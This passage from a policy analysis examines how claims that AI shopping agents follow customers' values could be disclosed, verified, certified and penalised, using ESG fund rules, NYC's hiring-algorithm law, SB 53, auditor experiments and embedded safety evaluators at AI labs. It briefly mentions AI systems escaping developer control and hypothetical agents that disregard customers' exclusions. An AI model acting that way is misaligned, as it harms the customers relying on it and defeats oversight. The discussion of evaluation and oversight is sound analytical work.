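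The best evidence on whether such rules change products or only their names comes from the EU guidelines. Ludwig, Mazzacurati and Piazza (2025) of ESMA studied nearly 1,000 notices that the EU's 25 largest fund managers sent to shareholders. A&O Shearman's *ESMA assesses impact of guidelines on use of ESG or sustainability-related terms* (2025) reports that 64% of the funds in the notices changed their names and 56% updated their investment policies. About a third of those that changed names also updated their policies, according to ESG Today's *Two-thirds of ESG Funds Change Names Following New EU Sustainable Fund Naming*. If these figures describe the same funds, about 43% changed only the name, 35% changed only the policy and 21% changed both.

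These are shares of only the funds that reacted, so the two-thirds that changed their names make up a smaller share of all ESG funds. Morningstar Sustainalytics counted at least 880 rebranded funds in the year to May 2025, or 19% of the 4,570 that the guidelines covered.

Most of the name changes removed every ESG term, and funds with more fossil fuel holdings were more likely to change their names. Funds that kept their ESG names cut the fossil fuel share of their portfolios more than other funds did, but IPE notes that this was partly due to money flowing in and out of the funds, and that the trend had started before the guidelines. The study gives good evidence that names became more accurate, but weaker evidence that the guidelines made portfolios greener.

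Category averages can exaggerate improvement. Suppose five "ESG" funds have 1% of their money in fossil fuels and five others have 4%, for an average of 2.5%. If the second five drop the term from their names, the average for "ESG" funds falls to 1%, even though no fund has changed its holdings. InfluenceMap's *EU Fund Names Shift After Implementation of Climate Criteria* reports that average fossil fuel exposure in "ESG" funds fell from 2.6% to 1.5% between June 2024 and May 2025, and name changes may explain part of that drop. Average exposure rose from 1.5% to 2.0% in "transition" funds, which face weaker exclusions.

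A more accurate fund name helps an investor who wants to avoid fossil fuels, even if the fund's holdings stay the same. Similarly, customers would benefit if a vendor stopped advertising that its agent "follows your values" after the agent failed a test. But Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that half of the funds that removed all their ESG terms adopted alternative wording. A vendor could likewise switch to "reflects what matters to you", so a rule on value claims should be based on the net impression they give, not on a list of forbidden words.

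### New York's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has tried mandatory disclosure for AI. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, post the results and notify candidates. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it relies on publicity to discourage bad results.

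Few employers published anything. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, or about 5% and 3%. The law applies only to tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

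This undermines the argument that disclosure needs no mandate. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if buyers assume the worst about silent sellers, the best sellers will disclose, then the next best, and so on until only the worst stay silent. The argument requires buyers to know that a silent seller has something to disclose, and New York's job applicants did not know this.

The researchers called their experience with some of the posted results "challenging, time-consuming and frustrating", according to the accountants' society NYSSCPA (2024). They concluded that the law was of very limited value to job seekers.

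Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law and called the agency's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. The website AI Audits USA reports that the agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The agency has promised to enforce the law more actively.

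A rule for value claims could avoid much of this trouble, because vendors have to advertise these claims to attract customers with them. If every vendor that made such a claim had to publish test results, a regulator could search for the advertisements and check whether each vendor had done so. The regulator would not have to find out what software the company used internally.

### What California's SB 53 covers

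Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their most powerful models. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. These developers all have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

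In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied because it intended the requirement only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could make the accusation because the framework was public, but the ambiguity gave OpenAI a defence. A framework for agents would have the same problem if it required "appropriate checks" of customers' exclusions.

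SB 53 doesn't cover most promises about a customer's values. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. An agent that buys the wrong detergent causes far less harm than that. The law also doesn't cover many agent vendors, because they rent their models and are too small. Even a large developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A vendor that sincerely believes an untested claim might therefore avoid liability under SB 53, although the FTC's reasonable basis rule would still apply.

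### Published behaviour specifications

Some AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These are a useful but partial template for what vendors of AI agents should publish. Anyone can compare a model's conduct with the text, as SpecEval did, or compare versions to see what the company has changed.

These documents are weak commitments, however, because they mainly describe what the company is aiming for, and both companies acknowledge that training is imperfect and that their models sometimes behave differently. A customer who sees a model depart from the text has probably found a defect rather than a broken promise. The documents also don't state how often the models comply. The legal position would change if a company advertised that its models always follow the document, because that would be a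 factual claim that needs evidence.

Ruth would also need to know whose instructions take priority. Both documents generally place the business that builds a product on the model above the person using it, within limits. The Model Spec tells models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI or other model providers on their own initiative, but this does not rule out a shop instructing its agent to promote the shop's own brand. Anthropic's constitution doesn't let businesses turn Claude against users' basic interests, but it isn't clear that a preference about detergent counts as one. A vendor therefore can't support its claim to follow Ruth's values by pointing to the model maker's specification, and has to publish its own rules.

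### A one-page disclosure

The page below is a proposal, filled in with invented results for the shopping agent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Promise | If you exclude products tested on animals, the agent buys only from brands on the current Leaping Bunny list or asks you first |
| Scope | Toiletries and cleaning products, including reorders and replacements. It checks brands but not their parent companies. We have not tested other values |
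| Coverage | The agent consulted the list in 1,247 of 1,260 relevant test orders (99%), or 98% by spending |
| Violation rate | 2 of 1,260 orders (0.16%), with a 95% upper bound of 0.5% |
| Weakest result | Replacements: 1 violation in 130 orders (0.8%), with a 95% upper bound of 3.6% |
| Missing-information rule | The agent asks you. It asked in 9% of orders, and a third of those questions were unnecessary |
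| Price | Compliant products cost 6% more on average. The agent asks before paying over 10% more |
| Conflicts of interest | Some brands pay us a 3% commission. Moving the commission between products changed the agent's purchases by 1 percentage point, give or take 4 |
| Version | Agent 4.2, with a model dated 18 June 2026 |
| Dates | Tested July to September 2026. Results expire on 31 March 2027, or sooner if we change the agent significantly |
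| Tester | Our own staff |
| Known problems | In May, an earlier version used outdated exclusions in 212 orders. We have fixed this and told the customers affected |

A careful vendor should already have most of this information. Chandrasekhar and colleagues advise companies to document the tests, scope limits and human review behind any claim about what an agent can do. The entry on scope would also have exposed WisdomTree's problem by requiring the firm to list the fossil fuel data it had not bought.

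The invented results support the claim of fewer than 1 violation in 200 orders overall, but not for replacements alone, so a customer whose supermarket often runs out of items might reasonably choose another agent. The results also don't establish that commissions "never" affect the choice, because the test could have missed an effect of several percentage points. The vendor should either run a larger test or keep commission data away from the software that ranks and chooses products, and publish which it has done.

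Vendors must also calculate the figures in the same way, or one could lower its violation rate by including orders that don't test the customer's values, such as bread and light bulbs. A regulator has to define which orders count, and preferably supply some of the test orders. It should keep those orders secret until the test so that vendors can't tune their agents to them.

Few customers will read even one page, so the advertisement could show only the promise, the violation rate and who tested it. Comparison sites and journalists could use the rest of the page, especially if vendors also published it in a standard format that software can read.

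The experience with Articles 8 and 9 suggests leaving out an overall grade until there are minimum criteria for earning one. Otherwise vendors would advertise a grade that showed only that they had filled in the form. Vendors also shouldn't be allowed to leave entries blank. A vendor that has not measured its violation rate should have to write "not tested" and repeat those words next to the claim in its advertising. When the vendor's own staff do the testing, customers have to trust that the published figures are true, which is a problem for independent verification to solve.

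## Choosing the verifier and designing the label

An outside firm could do the testing, but the vendor usually chooses and pays that firm, and might not hire it again after a bad result.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its air and water emissions.

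An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing false reports. Even so, some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study.

The study covered 473 plants. About half kept the usual arrangement, and the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others. They paid these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, so the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit and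 the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the standard in 29% of cases, and many of their readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to report falsely, which implies a false report in about 6% of cases. Some firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest auditors. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants, whose owners had the most to fear from the regulator.

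The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone wouldn't stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and rechecks alone would do little if auditors could still win business by being lenient. Random assignment wouldn't help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. The researchers also have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy improved reporting.

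A scheme for AI agents could copy the whole package by assigning each vendor a verifier from an approved list, paying verifiers from a common fund and having a second verifier recheck a fifth of the work. Rechecking should be easier than in Gujarat, where pollution changes from day to day. If the second verifier rescored the same logged orders, any disagreement would come from the scoring. Rerunning the orders is less conclusive because an agent's choices vary, so one honest verifier might find two violations and another five. Unusually low prices would be a warning sign here too. At the earlier price of £1 per order, checking 1,260 orders would cost £1,260, so a verifier that charges £500 is probably not checking them all.

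Two of Gujarat's advantages would be harder to copy. It had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, and there may not yet be that many organisations that know how to test a shopping agent. It also had a regulator that received the audits and could close a plant. The plants presumably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on more honest reports, but no authority regularly receives audits of whether agents follow customers' values.

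### ENERGY STAR and carbon offsets

ENERGY STAR is the American government's label for energy-efficient products. In 2010 it covered more than 40,000 products and relied largely on manufacturers' own statements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested it by inventing four companies between June 2009 and March 2010 (Government Executive, *Energy Star program comes under attack*, 2010). The companies submitted 20 fictitious products, of which the programme approved 15, rejected two and never answered about three (The Day, *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products*). The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock and an "air cleaner" that was a space heater with a feather duster attached. Real companies asked to buy two of the products because the fake firms appeared on the official list of partners.

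The test showed that the programme could not stop a fraud, but it did not show that fraud was common. A few months earlier, the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency, which helps run the programme, had tested 60 labelled products and found that all but one met the standard. Most manufacturers were apparently honest, or at least feared that a competitor would catch them.

Waters (2010), in *Energy Star program is under fire*, reported in April that the agencies and Senator Susan Collins were already preparing changes to the program. Since 2011, manufacturers have needed a test from a recognised laboratory and approval from an independent certifier, which must retest a sample of products every year. Manufacturers still choose and pay the certifier, as plants did in Gujarat, but the retests make a false approval riskier.

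The operators of a label for agents could use GAO's method to test their own verifiers. They could build an agent that follows exclusions on new purchases but ignores them on replacements, submit it under an invented company name, and see which verifiers pass it. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. Submitting a bad agent for testing harms nobody, unlike polluting a river to test an inspector, which would be unacceptable.

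Carbon offsets, unlike ENERGY STAR, had outside verifiers long before their failures became clear. A developer earns credits for emissions that its project prevents, for example by protecting a forest, and sells them to other companies. The developer typically chooses and pays the verifier. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) combined studies of 2,346 projects and estimated that less than 16% of their credits represented real reductions. West and colleagues (2023) compared 26 forest projects with similar unprotected land and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. Verra, the organisation that certified many of these projects, disputed the comparison. The exact figures depend on what researchers think would have happened to the forests otherwise, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

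Lenient verifiers are only part of the explanation, because the credits also depend on a forecast of what would happen without the project. Suppose a developer forecasts that a forest would lose 1,000 hectares without the project, and it loses 100 with it. Similar forests nearby suggest that it would otherwise have lost only 200. The developer gets credit for saving 900 hectares when it has saved 100. A verifier could measure every hectare honestly and still approve the credits if the programme's rules allowed the forecast.

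An agent's label could have the same fault. In the earlier example, Ruth's agent bought a listed brand in 92% of orders when she stated her exclusion and in 85% when she didn't. A scheme that credited the agent with the full 92% would be rewarding it mainly for the shop's range of products. Changing who pays the verifier wouldn't fix that, so the scheme's designers have to get the criteria right before they turn to the auditors.

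### The EU's rule on sustainability labels

The European Commission reviewed 232 environmental labels used in the EU and found that nearly half had weak verification or none. In response, the EU directive on green claims bans sustainability labels unless they come from a public authority or are based on a certification scheme. The ban covers labels about social characteristics as well as environmental ones.

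A certification scheme has to publish its requirements and be open on fair terms to any business that can meet them. Its owner must consult experts and other interested parties when writing the requirements, and must have a procedure for suspending or withdrawing the label. A third party, independent of both the business and the scheme's owner, has to monitor compliance.

This requirement would have disqualified ENERGY STAR's old procedure if a private company had run it, although the EU rule doesn't apply the same conditions to a public authority's label. It is less clear that the rule would prevent a repeat of Gujarat, because the recognised standards that the third party must follow on independence generally let the business pay for its own assessment.

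A "cruelty-free shopper" badge for AI agents would fall under the rule because it promotes an agent by reference to animal welfare, which the directive treats as a social characteristic. A badge for agents that "follow your instructions" probably wouldn't, because an agent could earn it while buying only animal-tested products for a customer who wanted them. An authority might still treat that badge as a sustainability label if the advertising around it were about ethical shopping.

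### Who controls a verifier inside the company

An outside verifier with access to staff and internal records can find problems that test purchases miss. But this access also gives the company more ways to influence the verifier, so the terms matter a great deal.

After finding that Inspire had applied its biblical criteria inconsistently, the SEC required it to hire an independent compliance consultant. Inspire chose and paid the consultant, but SEC staff could object to the choice, and Inspire couldn't dismiss the consultant without the staff's written approval. It also couldn't give the consultant any other work during the engagement or for two years afterwards. That removed much of the prospect of future business, the incentive that seems to have distorted the audits in Gujarat.

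The consultant had to review how Inspire selected investments, send a report to Inspire and the SEC staff within 180 days of the order, and return a year later. Inspire had to give the consultant access to its files and staff, and it couldn't use legal privilege to keep material from the SEC. Inspire could object to a recommendation, but if it and the consultant couldn't agree, the consultant's decision stood unless the SEC staff sided with Inspire. But the reports normally stay secret, so Inspire's investors can't use them to check whether the screening has improved.

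AI companies have recently given outside evaluators access voluntarily, but to review safety rather than whether products follow customers' values. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The six METR employees received equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in each category.

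METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much a right to redact can matter. The review examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions and explain where they depended on redacted material, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

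The review still revealed something the public could not have worked out. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic had publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but a reader might have assumed the speed-up was well below 2.

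OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms for its six-week project. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the individual staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

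| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who receives the full findings | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspire's consultant | Inspire, unless SEC staff object | Inspire and SEC staff | Normally nothing |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's findings, less Anthropic's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | OpenAI and the board committee | A report on released models, less redactions |

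Critics told NPR that OpenAI's pilot fell far short of the employee-like access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

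Apollo's team of six has four months, and its confidentiality terms are better than they might first appear. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal. Under the same terms, a verifier who heard about the gap in Vanguard's screening from one of its analysts would have needed Vanguard's confirmation or other proof before publishing it.

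According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, because publication could help attackers. It is harder to justify for value claims, because customers keep relying on the false claim. A scheme could give a vendor 14 days to correct factual errors in the verifier's report, provided the vendor stopped advertising the claim during that time.

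Vendors also have a weaker case for redactions than AI developers do. Publishing how many wrong detergents an agent bought wouldn't help anyone build a more powerful model. Commission agreements are commercially sensitive, but the verifier could publish their effect on purchases without naming the brands or the rates. A verifier of value claims could therefore have both Inspire's protection against dismissal and METR's right to publish, and could send the unredacted report to a regulator.

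### What existing AI certificates cover

Vendors can already get several certificates for their AI that customers could easily misread. The best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Auditors check whether the organisation has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for any product, so a vendor could hold a certificate while its agent broke Ruth's exclusion in 8% of orders, as long as the vendor had a satisfactory process for handling such errors.

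The American engineering association IEEE runs CertifAIEd, which can assess a particular AI system against criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and bias. This is closer to certifying a product. However, the scheme sets the criteria rather than the customer, so an agent might meet them and still ignore what its customer asked for.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched in 2025 by a company that also arranges insurance for them, comes closer still. It combines a review of the vendor's controls with repeated tests of the agent for failures such as leaking data, inventing facts or using tools without permission, but none of those tests covers a customer's ethical exclusions. An insurer that pays for an agent's failures has a reason to want accurate tests. It would have much less reason to care about Ruth's exclusion, since the wrong detergent rarely leads to an insurance claim.

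A certificate for the underlying model would be weaker evidence than a certificate for the agent. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, warned that evaluators who test only a model can miss the effect of the software around it, EconoTimes reports. That software might determine whether an agent consults the Leaping Bunny list. Solaiman also noted that testing complete agents is still expensive and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

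### A label for agents that follow a customer's values

Ruth couldn't learn what she wants to know from any of these certificates, so a value-following label would have to start from her claim. The combination proposed below builds on the tests described earlier.

| Design choice | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Result | Pass or fail, with the measured violation rate one click away |
| Scope | One agent, one value and named types of product |
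| Pass mark | No more than 2 violations in 1,260 representative orders, and separate minimum results for replacements and coverage |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner after a significant change |
| Surveillance | 200 covert orders every quarter |
| Withdrawal | Immediate suspension after a failed retest, and notice to customers |
| Verifier | Assigned at random, with a fifth of the work rechecked |
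| Funding | A levy on every labelled vendor according to its number of customers |

When violations are rare, small differences between agents' graded scores are mostly luck. Suppose two agents each break the specification once in 420 orders on average. In a test of 1,260 orders, each would average 3 violations, and the two would get different scores about five times in six, so a comparison site would often rank one above the other even though they are equally good. Graded scores do have advantages over a pass mark, because they would reward improvement and avoid the temptation, seen in Gujarat, to report results just inside the limit. They would make more sense if agents' violation rates varied widely, say from 0.1% to 5%, or if the scheme could run much larger tests.

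The pass mark also needs a limit on unnecessary questions, so that an agent can't pass by asking Ruth about every bottle of shampoo. The scheme should also publish the effect of stating the value.

The 200 covert orders each quarter check for serious deterioration. If four or more violations trigger a full retest, an agent exactly at the claimed limit of 1 in 200 would have about a 2% chance of an unnecessary retest each quarter. An agent whose violation rate had risen to 2% would have a 57% chance of a retest in the first quarter and an 81% chance within two quarters. At 5%, the check would almost certainly catch the problem in the first quarter. Smaller increases would mostly go undetected until the six-monthly test.

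If the scheme hosts the badge on its own server, it can remove a suspended badge from the vendor's site at once, which it couldn't do with a label printed on packaging already on the shelf. The badge should link to a public register that lists the agent's version, the verifier's name and past suspensions. Customers who relied on the label should also get a message about a suspension, because few people revisit the page where they signed up.

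At the earlier prices, testing one vendor costs £14,520 a year, made up of £2,520 for two full tests and £12,000 for 800 covert orders, before rechecks and staff. Testing 20 vendors with a million customers between them would cost about £290,000, or 29p per customer. A levy based on customer numbers would charge a vendor with 2,000 customers £580 instead of £14,520. Large vendors would object, with some justification, to subsidising their competitors. But a flat fee would keep small vendors out of the scheme, and large vendors also benefit if customers can trust the label.

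Central payment may not be the only way to keep verifiers honest. In *Kosher* (2013), the legal scholar Timothy Lytton describes how American food companies choose and pay private kosher certifiers, yet the certifiers have become fairly reliable. The certifying agencies, not the food companies, pay the inspectors. Agencies also rely on one another's approval of ingredients, and observant customers report suspected mistakes. A label for agents could copy the first two features. Customers who watch for mistakes would be harder to find, since many people would use an agent to avoid reading labels themselves.

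### The case against having a label

A label for one value could lead customers to trust an agent with every other value. Ruth might see the badge for animal testing, add an exclusion for forced labour and assume that someone had tested the agent on both. Better wording may not prevent this, because people recognise a logo without reading its conditions. Investors similarly treated two articles of an EU disclosure law as grades.

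The label could also distort what vendors work on. Animal testing is easier to certify than fair treatment of workers, and some customers have religious or political values that no verifier would think worth testing. Vendors would have a reason to improve the certified features and neglect the rest, so customers with unusual values might end up with worse agents than before. On this view, regulators should require adequate evidence and published results, and leave comparisons to journalists and consumer groups, rather than create another official-looking mark that few people understand.

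This objection is strong enough to rule out a general "follows your values" label. It is weaker against a badge that appears only beside the setting it covers. Ruth would see the badge next to "no animal testing" and the words "not tested" next to "no forced labour". The scheme could forbid vendors to use the badge anywhere else, including in general advertising. That would remove much of its marketing value, and vendors might decide it wasn't worth the fee. If so, regulators would do better to enforce the published test results than to broaden the badge until vendors wanted it.

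## Setting penalties that deter

A vendor can lie about its test results as easily as about its agent, so published results and labels help customers only if lying costs a vendor more than it earns. Suppose *G* is the gain from a false claim, *F* is the penalty and *p* is the detection probability, meaning the chance that someone discovers the claim is false and an authority penalises it. For a vendor that cares only about money, the claim doesn't pay if

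*p* × *F* > *G*

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in this way in 1968.

A shopping agent might have 200,000 subscribers who each pay an extra $3 a month because it "follows your values", though the vendor has done nothing to make this true. Over two years, the vendor would earn 200,000 × $3 × 24 = $14.4 million from the claim. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty would have to exceed $14.4 million / 0.2 = $72 million to deter the vendor. The SEC obtained $300,000 each from Wahed and Inspire. A penalty of that size would have an expected cost of $60,000, or 0.4% of what the vendor earned from the claim.

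Even 20% may be too high. According to *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), the ACCC reviewed 247 Australian businesses in October 2022 and found misleading environmental claims at 57% of them, or about 141. Very few of those businesses seem to have paid a penalty since.

The $72 million figure assumes that the vendor's only alternative is to drop the claim. If the vendor could do the work properly for $2 a month per customer, lying would save it $9.6 million, and any penalty above $48 million would make honesty more profitable. An authority can also raise the probability of detection. If covert orders increased it to 60%, a penalty above $24 million would be enough even if the vendor's only alternative were to drop the claim.

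The condition fits deliberate lies best. A vendor that believes an untested claim isn't weighing a penalty against a gain, though the threat of a penalty might persuade it to test the claim.

### How the court set Vanguard's penalty

ASIC proposed a penalty of A$24 million for Vanguard's various misleading statements about its "ethically conscious" fund, then took off 10% so that the total would not be excessive, leaving A$21.6 million. Vanguard proposed between A$9 million and A$11.25 million. ASIC did not try to calculate what Vanguard gained from the fund, and the judge agreed that the gain could not be calculated.

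The legal maximum did not help the Federal Court of Australia set Vanguard's penalty. It applied to each contravention, and the judge counted a new contravention every time a potential investor viewed a misleading statement. The limit per contravention was A$2.1 million for the statements first published in 2018. For the documents issued in July 2020, after Parliament had raised the limits, it was about A$25.6 million, a tenth of Vanguard's annual turnover. With thousands of views, the theoretical maximum was in the billions, which the court called "practically meaningless".

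So the judge weighed the circumstances. The conduct had lasted two and a half years, concerned the fund's main selling point and involved senior staff, but Vanguard had reported itself, cooperated fully and improved its procedures. The judge set the penalty at A$12.9 million, reduced from A$17.2 million by a 25% discount for cooperation.

The fund had earned Vanguard only about A$1 million in revenue by the end of 2020 and had made a loss every year. If all of that revenue counts as the gain, the penalty was about 12.5 times the gain and would deter a similar claim if the chance of detection were above 8%. But revenue probably understates the gain. The judge accepted that the claims had improved Vanguard's reputation and its ability to attract investors, and a company may run a fund at a loss for years in the hope of later profits.

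The penalty was also oddly distributed, with A$9 million for the formal disclosure documents and only A$2.7 million in total for the press release, interview and presentation, which the judge considered reckless. Gilbert + Tobin attributes the difference to the higher maximum penalty that applied to the later documents. An authority's choice between going to court and issuing infringement notices affects the amount even more. In 2022 Vanguard paid just A$39,960 to settle three ASIC infringement notices over inaccurate tobacco exclusions in another fund, without admitting liability.

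### What companies have paid, and what they could pay

| Company and year | Claim | Penalty | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWS, 2023 and 2025 | Sustainability in its investing | US$19 million to the SEC, then €25 million to German prosecutors | Worth about US$8 billion in 2021 |
| Vanguard Australia, 2024 | Ethical screening | A$12.9 million | A$26.1 million profit in 2022 |
| Mercer, 2024 | Excluded industries | A$11.3 million | About a third less turnover than Vanguard Australia |
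| Active Super, 2025 | Excluded industries | A$10.5 million | Not known |
| Clorox Australia, 2025 | "Ocean plastic" | A$8.25 million | American parent has sales of about US$7 billion |
| WisdomTree, 2024 | Excluded industries | US$4 million | About US$350 million revenue in 2023 |
| Walmart, 2022 | "Bamboo" textiles | US$3 million | About US$573 billion revenue |
| Kohl's, 2022 | "Bamboo" textiles | US$2.5 million | About US$19 billion revenue |
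| Wahed, 2022, and Inspire, 2024 | Religious investing | US$300,000 each | Not known |
| Delphia, 2024 | AI in its investing | US$225,000 | Not known |
| DoNotPay, 2025 | "Robot lawyer" | US$193,000 | Valued at about US$210 million in 2021 |
| Workado and IntelliVision, 2025 | Accuracy of AI software | None | Not known |

The deterrence condition compares a penalty with the gain from the claim, not with the company's revenue. Walmart's $3 million penalty looks trivial because the company takes in that much roughly every three minutes, but it may not have earned much from calling its towels bamboo. The AI-washing penalties are small by any measure.

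Statutory limits can also be too low. Suppose the shopping agent's vendor charges each customer $15 a month in total, so its turnover is $36 million a year.

| Law | Maximum for one contravention | For this vendor |
|---|---|---|
| UK consumer law | £300,000 or 10% of global turnover, whichever is higher | $3.6 million |
| EU consumer law | For coordinated cases across several countries, national law must allow at least 4% of turnover in those countries | At least $1.4 million, if all its sales are there |
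| Australian consumer law | The greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit, or 30% of turnover during the breach if the benefit is unknown | $43.2 million |
| Canadian competition law | The greater of C$10 million and three times the benefit, or 3% of global revenue if the benefit is unknown | $43.2 million |
| US FTC Act, first deception case | No fine | $0 |

None of these reaches $72 million, although an authority that proves many contraventions can seek more. A limit of three times the benefit deters only if the chance of detection is above one in three. Limits based on a percentage of turnover have little to do with the gain. They allow a huge fine against a supermarket that makes a minor claim about values, but only a small one against a start-up whose whole business depends on the claim. Gilbert + Tobin point out that they also hit companies with low profit margins harder.

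### Why the FTC's first order often carries no fine

The FTC Act generally allows no penalty for a first deceptive claim, according to JD Supra. For decades the FTC worked around this by asking courts to make companies give up their profits or refund customers under Section 13(b) of the act, which mentions only injunctions. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about payday loans with misleading terms. Lower courts had ordered the defendants to pay $1.27 billion (Cooley, *AMG v. FTC*, 2021), and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision (Villafranco, *Supreme Court Finds Section 13(b) Does Not Allow for Monetary Remedies*, 2021). The FTC can still use Section 13(b) to stop a practice, but not to recover money.

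The FTC can recover money under Section 19, but this takes longer. Perkins Coie explains that the agency must first win a final order in its own administrative proceedings, then show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A vendor that hid bad test results might meet that standard. A vendor that believed in its agent but never tested it probably wouldn't, so the FTC would struggle to recover anything for that vendor's customers.

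A first order matters mainly because the company can be penalized for breaking it. Mondaq puts the penalty at up to $53,088 per violation, so about 1,360 violations at the maximum could reach $72 million. The FTC can also seek money in a first case if the company has broken certain rules, such as those on telemarketing. Greenberg Traurig adds that state attorneys general and private class actions can pursue money that the FTC can't.

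The FTC has one other way to make a first case expensive. If it has established in earlier litigation that a practice is deceptive, it can notify companies of this, and those that knowingly continue the practice can face penalties. In January 2010 it sent letters warning 78 retailers about selling rayon as "bamboo", because manufacturers make rayon with toxic chemicals. It used those letters in 2022 to obtain the penalties from Kohl's and Walmart.

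In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sent notices about unsubstantiated claims to nearly 700 companies, mainly sellers of medicines and supplements. It could send similar notices to vendors of AI agents very cheaply, though the vendors might dispute whether old decisions about other products cover theirs.

### Whether enforcement changes what companies do

The effect of greenwashing cases on share prices is easier to measure than their effect on conduct. Schultz, Senn and van 't Klooster (2024), in *Restoring Trust in Sustainable Finance*, examined 90 events at large banks and asset managers between 2021 and 2024. They compared each company's share price over three days with the price predicted from market movements. Prices fell by 6.5% relative to this prediction when an authority announced an investigation, and by 5.3% after a raid. Allegations, lawsuits and fines had no statistically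 significant effect.

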